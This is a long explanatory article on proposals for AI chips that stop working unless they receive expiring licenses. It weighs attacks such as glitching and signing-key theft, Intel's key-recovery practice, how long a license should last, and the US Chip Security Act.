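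This result depends heavily on the number of blocks. With 1,000 blocks instead of 10,000, the same attacker would succeed on about 37% of chips. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would barely be enough for a block once designers add features such as glitch detectors. If a well-protected block needed ten times as many, a designer would have to use 5% of an H100's transistors to fit 10,000 blocks, or include only 1,000.

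The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt per block. This is reasonable for a cut that ruins the circuit if it fails. But a failed glitch may leave the block locked, and the attacker can try again. Petrie suggests detectors that wipe a block's allowance when they sense a glitch. The attacker would lose any progress on that block, but could keep trying unless the detector also did permanent damage.

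### How many blocks an attacker has to defeat

Petrie's paper gives two answers to this question. He writes in the introduction that an attacker would have to get past every block, but later writes that disabling "the majority" would be enough. The attacker's chances depend heavily on which is right. In the example above, an average of ten blocks per chip would still be locked after the attack. If the chip could work with any 20 of its blocks still locked, the attacker would succeed on more than 99% of chips. If a bare majority were enough, even a method that worked on 60% of blocks would almost always succeed.

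A chip might well work without some of its blocks. Chipmakers routinely sell processors with a few faulty sections switched off, and the rest of the chip works normally. If each block controlled only its own small section, an attacker might be able to switch off the sections that were still locked and accept a slightly slower chip. Petrie's design therefore needs blocks in places the chip can't do without, such as the paths that carry data between sections.

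But making every block essential would make the chip less reliable for lawful owners. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down in a given year. A chip that needs all 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of failing that year from a broken block, and an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. A designer could avoid this by letting the chip tolerate a few broken blocks, but that would also help an attacker. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop lawful use and expects chipmakers to manage the risk as they do for other circuits.

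### When one attack defeats every block

The multiplication works only if the attacker has to defeat each block separately. If all 10,000 are copies of one circuit, they share its mistakes. Suppose the circuit wrongly accepts a signature made up entirely of zeros. An attacker who discovered this could send the same false license to every block on every chip. As with the Nintendo Switch's start-up code, the manufacturer could not correct the mistake on chips it had already sold.

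If there is even a 1% chance that the design contains such a flaw and an attacker finds it, the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 0.005% to just over 1%. Adding more blocks would not reduce this risk. Almost all of it comes from the quality of the design, which is very hard to measure.

An attacker might also run a program that uses only the parts of the chip that no block controls, which Petrie calls "execution bypass." He proposes examining the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks control every path for computation and data. If the designers missed a path, programmers could write software that uses it and share it with anyone who owned the same chip. Even a slow path could be worth using, just as miners were glad to get 70% of a card's speed.

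Some physical attacks might also affect many blocks at once. A single voltage glitch could reach every block that shares a power supply. Petrie proposes that the blocks run their checks at random times, so that one pulse could not hit them all at the same step.

Ansari agrees that even a powerful government could not afford to edit thousands of chips individually. He thinks the more serious threat from governments is a hidden weakness added during design or manufacturing, because every chip in a production run would have it. Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. A small sample might be enough to catch a change that is on every chip, but only if inspectors can recognise it among billions of transistors.

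Petrie would put several kinds of block on each chip to limit shared mistakes. Some could use different signature methods, including ones designed to resist future quantum computers. Others could use a secret key shared with the issuer, or no cryptography at all. If three kinds each had an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three had one would be one in a million. But the flaws might not be independent if the same engineers designed all three.

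The block without cryptography shows that a design on paper can be weaker than it looks. Petrie would give each block 10,000 secret bits, which the issuer also knows. For each license, the block picks 50 of them at random and the issuer has to supply their values. After five years of monthly licenses, plus some extra licenses for restarts, an attacker who had read every license could know half the bits. Petrie estimates that forging a license would then take 2^25 guesses, or about a year at one guess a second.

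An attacker who gets a new selection of bits with every guess could do much better, because some selections happen to contain mostly known bits. The attacker has a one-half chance of knowing each bit and can guess an unknown bit with even odds, so the chance of getting any one bit right is 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. At one guess a second, this would take about 20 days on average. Success would still unlock only one block for one license term, so the flaw is not fatal, and designers could probably fix it by using more secret bits.

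### What engineers have built and tested

The parts of a security block exist separately, and Petrie cites published circuits for generating random numbers and checking signatures. But he offers no working block, and no AI chip containing such blocks for outside experts to attack. He expects the work to need substantial support from leading chip designers, and writes that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture.

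Ansari worries that the blocks would be exposed across the whole surface of the chip. He describes an early-stage alternative design called flexHEG, in which a separate processor monitors everything that goes into or out of the AI chip. Both would sit inside a tamper-resistant enclosure that could erase secret keys or disable the chip if someone broke in. A single enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of tiny circuits, but an attacker would only have to defeat that one enclosure.

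Ansari also warns that an attacker could learn secret keys by measuring a block's power use. This is a problem for blocks that contain a key shared with the issuer, but much less so for Petrie's main design, whose blocks contain only a public verification key. Glitches are a threat to both kinds of block.

Supporters of hardware controls have acknowledged these doubts. Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could regulate AI through computing power, co-wrote the 2024 RAND report that proposed offline licensing. Ansari quotes the report's warning that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Heim and his colleagues also called for more research into whether such controls could stay secure in an adversary's hands. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against well-funded attackers, possibly including governments, as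 an unsolved problem.

Ansari argues that imperfect protection can be enough for companies and smugglers, as long as unlocking a chip is more expensive than obeying the rules. For governments, he thinks the protection should leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later. However, a government that openly decided to unlock its chips would have little reason to let the inspectors in.

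## Can the issuer recover from a stolen key or a security flaw?

The issuer could recover from many firmware flaws by refusing to renew a chip's license until its owner installed a fix. A stolen signing key would be much harder to deal with, because anyone who had it could renew their own licenses and the issuer couldn't make them install anything.

When Intel discloses a flaw in the protected areas of its processors, it issues new certificates the same day, but its default check does not require the repair until 12 months later.

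### What a thief could do with the signing key

A shorter license term would hardly slow down a thief with the signing key, because a computer can sign a license in a fraction of a second. In Petrie's 2025 design, 100,000 chips with 10,000 security blocks each would need a billion licenses at every renewal. One processor core making 20,000 signatures a second would sign them all in about 14 hours.

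Someone who stole the issuer's key could sell forged licenses or publish the key, as happened with the PlayStation 3 and HDCP keys. Anyone with a chip that accepted the key could then run a small license server and never contact the issuer again.

The issuer might not notice the theft, because forged licenses would pass every test and leave no trace in the issuer's records. A chip's attestation report could reveal a license ID that the issuer never granted, but an owner with forged licenses doesn't need to send reports. The issuer might then assume that the owner had retired the chips.

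### Protecting the signing key

Petrie recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder in the issuer's network might still get the module to sign false licenses, but only until the issuer shut the intruder out. Expiry would limit the damage because those licenses would eventually run out, but the chip would have to reject very large allowances, or a single false license could last for years.

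Another defence is to have several regulators sign each license. Petrie (2024) also suggests requiring signatures from only a fraction of them, such as two-thirds.

Suppose each of three regulators has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent and all three signatures are required, the chance that enough keys are stolen to forge a license is one in a million. If any two signatures are enough, the chance is about one in 3,400. The risk would be higher if all three regulators used the same type of security module and it had a flaw.

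Requiring all three signatures protects better against theft than requiring two, but any one regulator could then stop every renewal by refusing to sign or by losing its key. If two signatures were enough, the other two regulators could still renew licenses. O'Gara and colleagues list systems for issuing licenses jointly as a subject for further research.

Petrie also considers an attacker who destroys the signing key instead of stealing it. If no copy survived, every chip that needed the key would stop working permanently once its allowance ran out. He proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

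A separate key for each batch of chips would limit what a thief gained. If the issuer divided one million chips into twenty equal batches, one stolen batch key would expose 50,000 chips, or 5% of the total.

The benefit of batch keys depends on who owns the chips in each batch. A developer that had bought 50,000 chips from each of two batches could unlock half of its chips with one stolen key. If the chipmaker had mixed all twenty batches evenly before selling them, the same key would unlock only about 5,000 of the developer's chips. Batch keys would also help little if the issuer stored all twenty in the same place and a thief broke in.

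### Replacing the verification key

To make chips reject licenses signed with a stolen key, the issuer would have to replace the matching verification key on every chip, which may be impossible.

Petrie's 2025 design fixes the verification key in the circuits during manufacturing. He chose this over writing the key into the chip afterwards, because someone could then write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. O'Gara and colleagues also want the key in memory nobody can modify. The same protection also stops the issuer from replacing the key.

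If a thief stole the signing key for these chips, only new chips would solve the problem. The issuer could stop using the key, but lawful owners' chips would then run out of licenses while the thief's kept working. It could instead keep signing with the stolen key so that lawful owners' chips kept working, but it would have no control over anyone else who had the key.

Fixed keys also make batches more expensive. The chip's verification key comes from the masks, the stencils that manufacturers use to pattern circuits onto silicon, so each new key would require at least one new mask.

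In the 2024 design, the verification key is part of the firmware, so the chipmaker can replace it with an update. The update would also advance the rollback counter to stop owners from returning to the old key. Updated chips would reject licenses signed with the stolen key, even if smugglers later got hold of the chips.

But smugglers who already had chips would refuse the update that replaces the key. If owners updated 48,000 of the 50,000 chips in an exposed batch, those chips would reject licenses forged with the stolen key, but the 2,000 held by smugglers would keep accepting them.

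A replaceable verification key is also only as safe as the key that the chipmaker uses to sign firmware. Someone who stole the firmware key could replace the issuer's verification key with their own or remove the license check altogether. They could give the altered firmware a high version number so that rollback protection would accept it as a new release. Petrie adds that an attacker might not need to steal the firmware key, because an employee of the chipmaker could put a back door into a genuine update.

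A compromise would be to build several verification keys into each chip and keep the matching spare signing keys offline. If the first key leaked, an update could permanently disable it, and the issuer would switch to the next. Nvidia already lists key revocation among the H100's start-up protections. However, a smuggler could refuse the update that disables the leaked key too.

### Making repairs a condition of renewal

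Renewal is more useful against firmware flaws. With the security module that CNAS proposes, chip owners "would have no choice but to update" after the manufacturer fixed a flaw.

An offline chip can't detect by itself that newer firmware exists. The issuer would have to supply that information, perhaps by including a minimum firmware version in each license. Alternatively, the issuer could require attestation and grant a new license only if the chip's report showed that the owner had installed the repair.

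The attestation report would have to include the rollback counter as well as the firmware version. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that version 8 fixes, but a chip's counter is still at 5. The owner could install version 8, send a report, collect new licenses and then return to version 7. Advancing the counter to 8 prevents this. Petrie is not sure that existing attestation reports include the counter, and suggests adding it if they don't.

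The counter matters even for chips that have never run the flawed version. A chip last updated to version 5 will accept version 7, the flawed release, at any time, even years after version 8 comes out. Version 7 has a genuine signature, so an attacker who saved a copy could use it on every such chip.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new firmware to find the flaw. An owner whose license had three weeks left would have that long to exploit the flaw before needing a renewal from the issuer. A shorter license term would leave less time, though a few days might be enough if someone had already published a program to exploit the flaw.

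Owners who have already removed the license check need no renewals, so the issuer can't force them to repair their chips by withholding renewals. It could protect only other chips, much as the Blu-ray authority could protect only new discs.

The issuer would also have no good option if the flaw were in hardware that can't be updated, because there might be no repair it could require. It could keep renewing licenses for chips it knew were vulnerable, or refuse and shut down every lawful chip of that design.

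It is therefore important to find flaws before the chips reach customers. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in current AI chips' security features. Petrie wants researchers from outside the chipmakers to attack the design, because a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to its customers than about security.

### How Intel changes the keys

SGX, the protected area in Intel processors that PowerDVD used for 4K discs, is a trusted execution environment. TDX is a newer kind that protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer like those that cloud companies rent out. Before sending secret data to a machine, a customer can use attestation to check that the machine has the latest security updates.

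Intel calls its repair procedure trusted computing base recovery. The trusted computing base is everything that must work properly for the protection to hold. Intel can update some of it, including the processor's firmware, but not the processor's logic circuits. Anati (2016) notes in *TEE*, an Intel presentation, that new firmware can still work around many hardware flaws.

Each updatable part has a security version number, which Intel can raise when it fixes a flaw. Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel writes in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that the processor uses this number for rollback protection when it loads new microcode (its internal firmware).

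When the firmware gets a new version number, the processor also derives new keys from a permanent root key with a one-way function. The old firmware can't derive these keys, but repaired firmware can still derive the old keys for stored data, so customers don't lose their files. In the system that Anati described, the machine also had to register a new attestation key with Intel.

An attacker who had used the old flaw to copy an attestation key would therefore have only the unrepaired version's key. Changing the key with the repair would be valuable for AI chips, because a firmware flaw might let an owner send false reports. If the key stayed the same, the owner could use a copy to claim that the chip had the repair.

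However, the procedure renews keys inside customers' machines, not the keys Intel uses to sign firmware and certificates. It is good evidence that a manufacturer can restore trust after a firmware flaw, but it doesn't show that a license issuer could recover from the theft of its own signing key.

### How long Intel's repairs take

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives two dates for each recent recovery. Intel issues new certificates on the first date, when customers can start checking for the repair. Intel adds the repair to its default check on the second date.

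| Recovery | Intel discloses the flaws | Default check includes the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In March 2026, a machine could therefore pass the default check without any of the repairs from these three recoveries. A stricter check was available, but customers had to know about it and ask for it.

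The delay used to be much shorter. Fortanix, a company that sells security software, says old and new versions of Intel's verification data were once valid together for at most six weeks. Intel extended the overlap to six months for its March 2024 recovery and to 12 months for its November 2024 recovery. Fortanix objected that customers might not be able to tell which version they had received, so a cloud provider could delay repairs without customers knowing.

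Intel had a practical reason to allow more time to install repairs. It warns that requiring a repair immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users, because many would not have installed it yet. It says customers may need to accept out-of-date machines, within limits, to keep their businesses running.

If a chip license issuer gave owners 12 months to repair a known flaw, it would renew a flawed chip's 30-day license about 12 times. The license term would then have little effect on how quickly owners made the repair.

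Intel's verification data also expires, typically after 30 days. For operators who want as much time as possible, Intel recommends downloading the old data the day before the new data comes out. They can then keep using the old data while they install the fix. The owner of an AI chip could do much the same by renewing the chip's license the day before the issuer began requiring new firmware.

### Who has to install the repairs

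Intel can't complete a repair alone. Many of its fixes require a new BIOS, which customers get from their computer's manufacturer. The operator then has to install it and restart the machine. The operator can install some fixes without a restart, but for SGX still has to close and reopen every protected program.

A machine may fail attestation even after all this work. Intel's support page *Encountered Error* tells affected customers to install the newest BIOS from the computer's maker and reset the SGX settings. Some flaws also require developers to change their own programs, and Intel's attestation data can't show whether they have done so.

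Some recovery steps are automatic. Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow* describes how, after a firmware update, software on the machine obtains new keys for Intel's management engine, a security controller. Changing the keys may therefore be much easier than getting every company involved to test and install the update.

The updates themselves can cause problems. In 2022, Intel planned to start requiring a set of repairs on 19 July, but postponed the date after some products malfunctioned. It aimed to set a new date no later than 18 April 2023, a delay of up to nine months.

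From mid-May 2025, Intel's stricter attestation check required some customers to install a new BIOS when a simpler microcode update should have been enough. Intel planned to correct this on 8 August. The processors kept running because a failed attestation doesn't switch them off. If AI chips had needed to pass the same check to renew their licenses, lawful owners could have lost the use of their chips because of the issuer's mistake.

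Security repairs also end eventually. Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing life, Intel stops assessing it for flaws, and after the next recovery the processor can no longer get a positive attestation result. An issuer with the same rule would shut down old AI chips that still worked, but without it the issuer would have to license chips whose flaws were no longer being fixed.

### When an attacker can copy the new key too

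In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks that could extract secrets from trusted execution environments. Intel and AMD responded that the technology was not designed to prevent such attacks.

New keys help only if the repair also blocks the method used to steal the old ones. If an attacker can work out a processor's attestation key by measuring its memory traffic, a firmware update might replace the key without preventing the same attack on the new one.

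In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, an Intel customer named Elod pointed out that the seller of a second-hand processor could extract a key from it months before the sale, then use the key after the buyer started using the processor. Elod asked whether issuing new keys, auditing the machine and locking it away would restore trust.

That might work for a company protecting its own machines from outsiders, but the issuer of an AI chip license has to protect the chip from its owner, who would control physical access to it.

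## How long should a license last, and what does it cost lawful owners?

A license term of a few weeks is probably short enough. One-day licenses would stop smuggled chips only slightly sooner and would leave lawful owners almost no time to repair a lost connection. An issuer would gain more by detecting smuggling quickly and preventing hacks that still work after a license is renewed than by shortening the term further.

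In early December 2026, the US Congress was preparing to pass the Chip Security Act, which is meant to reveal whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations but does not require those chips to stop working.

### A simple model of the license term

Nobody is known to have run such a scheme, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a smuggler diverts a chip to a forbidden buyer, who runs it constantly. The issuer notices 60 days later and stops renewing the chip's license. If licenses last 30 days, the current one has between zero and 30 days left, or 15 on average, so the buyer can use the chip for about 75 days in total. Without a license requirement, the chip could run for its whole working life, assumed here to be five years, or 1,826 days.

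If half of all diverted chips have a break that survives renewal, such as the permanent removal of the license check, those chips run for the full 1,826 days, and the average for all diverted chips rises to about 950 days. Cutting the license term from 30 days to one day would then reduce this average by only about 7 days, and the issuer would have to grant 30 times as many licenses.

The general formula is:

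average running time = (1 − s)(D + T/2) + sL

Here, s is the share of diverted chips with a surviving break, D is the time until the issuer notices, T is the license term, and L is the chip's working life. The table shows the average running time in days for several values of s and T.

| License term | No breaks survive | 1% survive | 10% survive | 50% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 61 | 78 | 237 | 943 |
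| 30 days | 75 | 93 | 250 | 951 |
| 365 days | 243 | 258 | 401 | 1,034 |

The share of breaks that survive matters because each surviving break adds about 1,750 days of use. The license term affects only chips without a surviving break, and adds half its length to their running time. Reducing the share of surviving breaks from 50% to 49.6% would therefore help about as much as replacing monthly licenses with daily ones.

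A smuggler with 1,000 chips would lose about 500 of them within three months and keep the other 500 for five years, so the average of 950 days does not describe a typical chip. If the issuer's main concern is a large training run, the number of chips that keep running matters more than the average.

Diversions that the issuer never notices have the same effect as surviving breaks. A front company whose false applications always succeed can keep its chips running for years with genuine licenses. Better inspections would help the issuer notice more diversions, and notice them sooner. Noticing a diversion after 30 days instead of 60 would prevent 30 days of unauthorized use on every chip that still needed renewals, about twice as much as switching from monthly to daily licenses would.

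Short license terms are more valuable if an attacker has to repeat expensive work at each renewal. Suppose that getting past one renewal takes an hour of skilled work per chip. About 60 full-time workers could keep 10,000 chips running under monthly licenses, while daily licenses would require 1,250 people working eight hours every day. But if software could automate this work, the shorter term would make little difference.

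### What a smuggler can finish before the chips stop

An expired license can stop a chip, but it doesn't affect what the chip has already produced. If a developer finishes training a model while the licensing system is temporarily broken, the model will still work after the licenses run out, on any suitable chips the developer can find.

To interrupt a training run, the issuer has to notice the diversion and let the last license run out before the run ends. The detection time D plus the license term T must therefore be less than the length of the run. If the issuer takes 60 days to notice, licenses must last less than 30 days to be sure of interrupting a 90-day run. A run that takes less than 60 days would finish no matter how short the license term was.

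Training runs have been getting longer, which helps the issuer. According to the research group Epoch AI, the training time of notable models has grown 20% a year since 2010, doubling about every four years.

Epoch AI also argues that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. It expected the largest runs to reach that length by around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. It based this analysis on leading language models released after 2020 whose training times it could estimate.

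A nine-month run takes about 270 days, so a license term under 210 days would be short enough to interrupt it. A yearly license would be too long, because a smuggler could divert the chips just after a renewal and use them for almost a full year, even if the issuer noticed the next day.

A developer might avoid the deadline by using more chips for less time. A job that takes 270 days on 10,000 chips would in theory take about 68 days on 40,000, although adding chips brings diminishing returns. The developer would also have to smuggle four times as many chips, which would be harder to hide. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if a run were interrupted, they could continue from the latest copy on other chips.

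The final training run is also only part of the work. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of research and development computing at three companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer whose smuggled chips worked for only 75 days would have little time for the experiments that normally come first, but it could run those experiments on chips it was allowed to use and save the smuggled ones for the final run.

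### When lawful owners cannot renew

Lawful owners need enough time to repair a fault before their licenses run out. An owner with a 30-day license could renew it every day and always have about 29 days left. Microsoft's KMS similarly renews a 180-day activation every week. But a diverted chip would also have almost a full license left when the issuer stopped renewing it, so in the example it would run for about 90 days instead of 75.

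With a one-day license, a network fault that lasted a weekend would stop the whole data center. If each chip earned $2 an hour, for example, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose $4.8 million per idle day.

Expiry dates can also surprise the companies that set them. In March 2025, many of Google's second-generation Chromecasts, which play internet video on a television, stopped working because a security certificate about ten years old had expired. Google had to send out an update to repair the devices.

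A chip license scheme would probably depend on similar certificates, for example to confirm a chip's identity during attestation. These may be easier to forget than the licenses. Staff who renew licenses every month will quickly notice a problem, but the people who set a certificate to expire in ten years may have left the company by then.

Chips in both of Petrie's designs also lose their unused allowance in a power cut, so a longer license term would not help them restart. With the 2025 design, spare licenses would not help either. If a storm cut both the power and the internet connection, even chips that had 29 days of allowance left could not restart until the owner had contacted the issuer.

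The owner would also have to exchange a lot of data. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 security blocks each, the nonces would total 16 gigabytes. The signatures on the new licenses would add about 64 gigabytes, assuming 64 bytes each. Over a backup satellite link of 10 megabits a second, the exchange would take about 18 hours.

### An issuer that fails or comes under pressure

If the issuer stopped issuing licenses, every chip that relied on it would stop working within about one license term. If the issuer were a government agency, a six-week shutdown over a budget dispute would outlast a 30-day license. Hackers could cause the same damage by keeping the issuer's servers offline, and a shorter license term would give the issuer less time to recover.

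Petrie says attackers must not be able to use the security blocks to shut out lawful owners. But his 2025 paper does not cover how the issuer decides whom to authorise. If the issuer refuses a renewal, the chip responds the same way whether the reason is smuggling, a clerical error or a trade dispute.

Governments can change their minds about who may have chips well within a chip's working life. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By November 2026, Nvidia said it had halted those shipments. The same month, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipping advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces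 new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Restrictions on shipments do not switch off chips that a data center in Malaysia already has. If those chips had needed expiring licenses, the issuer could have applied a new policy to them by refusing the next renewal. Supporters of a global "pause button" want this power. But a lawful buyer would have to consider the risk that a change of government or policy would disable the chips, and might prefer a supplier whose chips need no license.

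### What the remedies give an attacker

The simplest remedy is a longer license term. Petrie suggests that licenses last long enough, perhaps several days, for communication to be restored by another route. But a longer term would also let diverted chips run longer. In the illustrative model, extending the term from 30 days to a year would give a diverted chip about 170 more days of use if no breaks survived. Petrie acknowledged this trade-off in 2024, when he proposed choosing the number of licenses per chip to limit the burden on owners while keeping the ability to halt chips in an emergency.

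Reserve licenses would let an owner keep running chips through a long outage, but three spare 30-day licenses would also let a smuggler run a diverted chip for 90 more days. The issuer could allow reserves only for owners who had passed inspections. However, reserves don't work in designs that use nonces.

With several issuers, one failure or one government's refusal doesn't have to stop everyone's chips. If there are n issuers and a license needs signatures from k of them, an attacker must control k issuers to forge a license. Renewals stop only if n − k + 1 issuers refuse or fail. With five issuers and three required signatures, it takes three issuers to forge a license and three to block renewals. Requiring fewer signatures would make renewals more dependable but forgery easier.

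Other ways of delivering licenses give up less security. Petrie proposes sending nonces and licenses by satellite or on hand-carried storage devices. These routes don't weaken the signature, but a smuggler could use a courier to hide where the chips are. The issuer would then need attestation or an inspection to check whether a request came from the approved site.

A chip with an expired license could also slow down instead of stopping, as in the RAND design that falls back to 1% of normal performance. This might let a lawful owner save work and keep basic services going. A smuggler with 10,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of about 100 normal ones, too little to matter for a very large training run.

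### The "kill switch" dispute

The argument over remote control of AI chips became public in the summer of 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In an August statement, it also argued against adding back doors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Nvidia accepted software features that customers control, but opposed permanent hardware controls that customers could not switch off.

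Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that they aren't asking for a kill switch. In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," and agrees with it. The group favours location checks that a chipmaker could add through a software update. A chip that had moved to another country would fail the check but keep working normally. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, also denies that the bill calls for kill switches.

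Opponents compare such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government project that put a device for reading encrypted messages into communications equipment. Security experts objected that criminals could exploit it too, and the government abandoned the project. CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks need no new hardware and give no access to a customer's data, and that companies would run them openly.

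These replies defend location checks convincingly but expiring licenses poorly. An issuer of expiring licenses could disable a chip by refusing to renew its license, which is the main thing people fear from a kill switch. Petrie's 2025 design also needs new hardware, and he would prefer a regulator to a chipmaker as the decision-maker. Like a location check, though, a basic license would not let the issuer read the customer's data.

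Unlike an ordinary kill switch, an expiring license has no "off" command for a hacker to send. To shut down lawful chips, a hacker would have to block their renewals and wait for their allowances to run out. With 30-day licenses, owners might have weeks to respond. This helps against hackers, but it would not reassure a Chinese company that feared the US government itself would refuse the renewals.

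### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act does not require expiring licenses, and location checks are one of several ways to comply with it. The bill entered the House on 15 May 2025, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that an early version would have required location verification within 180 days. The government would then have studied further measures, including reducing a chip's performance, and could have made them mandatory within two years.

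The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, then proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-center chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern.

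Exporters could meet this requirement through regular on-site audits or inventories, or a US-based company that keeps secure control of the chips could periodically confirm that it still has them all. The bill calls these confirmations "attestations", but the company makes them, and they need not involve a signed report from the chip. Both options would work for a data center with no internet connection.

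The third option is to check the chip's location over a network. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The response time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but never closer.

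Supporters quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* say a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is, not what it is computing.

If a check fails, the Commerce Department could require the company to report it, but the chip would keep running. In the illustrative model, the bill would therefore only shorten the time before someone notices a diversion. A location check could be much more effective when combined with a license. If the check revealed a diversion after 5 days, a chip with a 30-day license and no surviving break would run for an average of about 20 days after being diverted. Without the license, the authorities would have to find and seize the chip to stop it.

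Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. This wording does not plainly forbid the department from requiring a kill switch, so CAIS Action Fund goes further than the text when it says the bill explicitly forbids them.

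The question could matter later, because the bill requires the department to study stronger mechanisms within two years and allows it to mandate them. The study would have to cover methods of preventing unauthorised chip use and estimate what it would cost to defeat those methods on a large scale. The department could waive the bill's requirements if they placed too great a burden on US competitiveness.

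The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved the bill on 3 December 2026, removing the last obstacle to including it in the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that the bill had changed little during them. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

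In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a claim by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the safeguards. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

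On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reported that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits.
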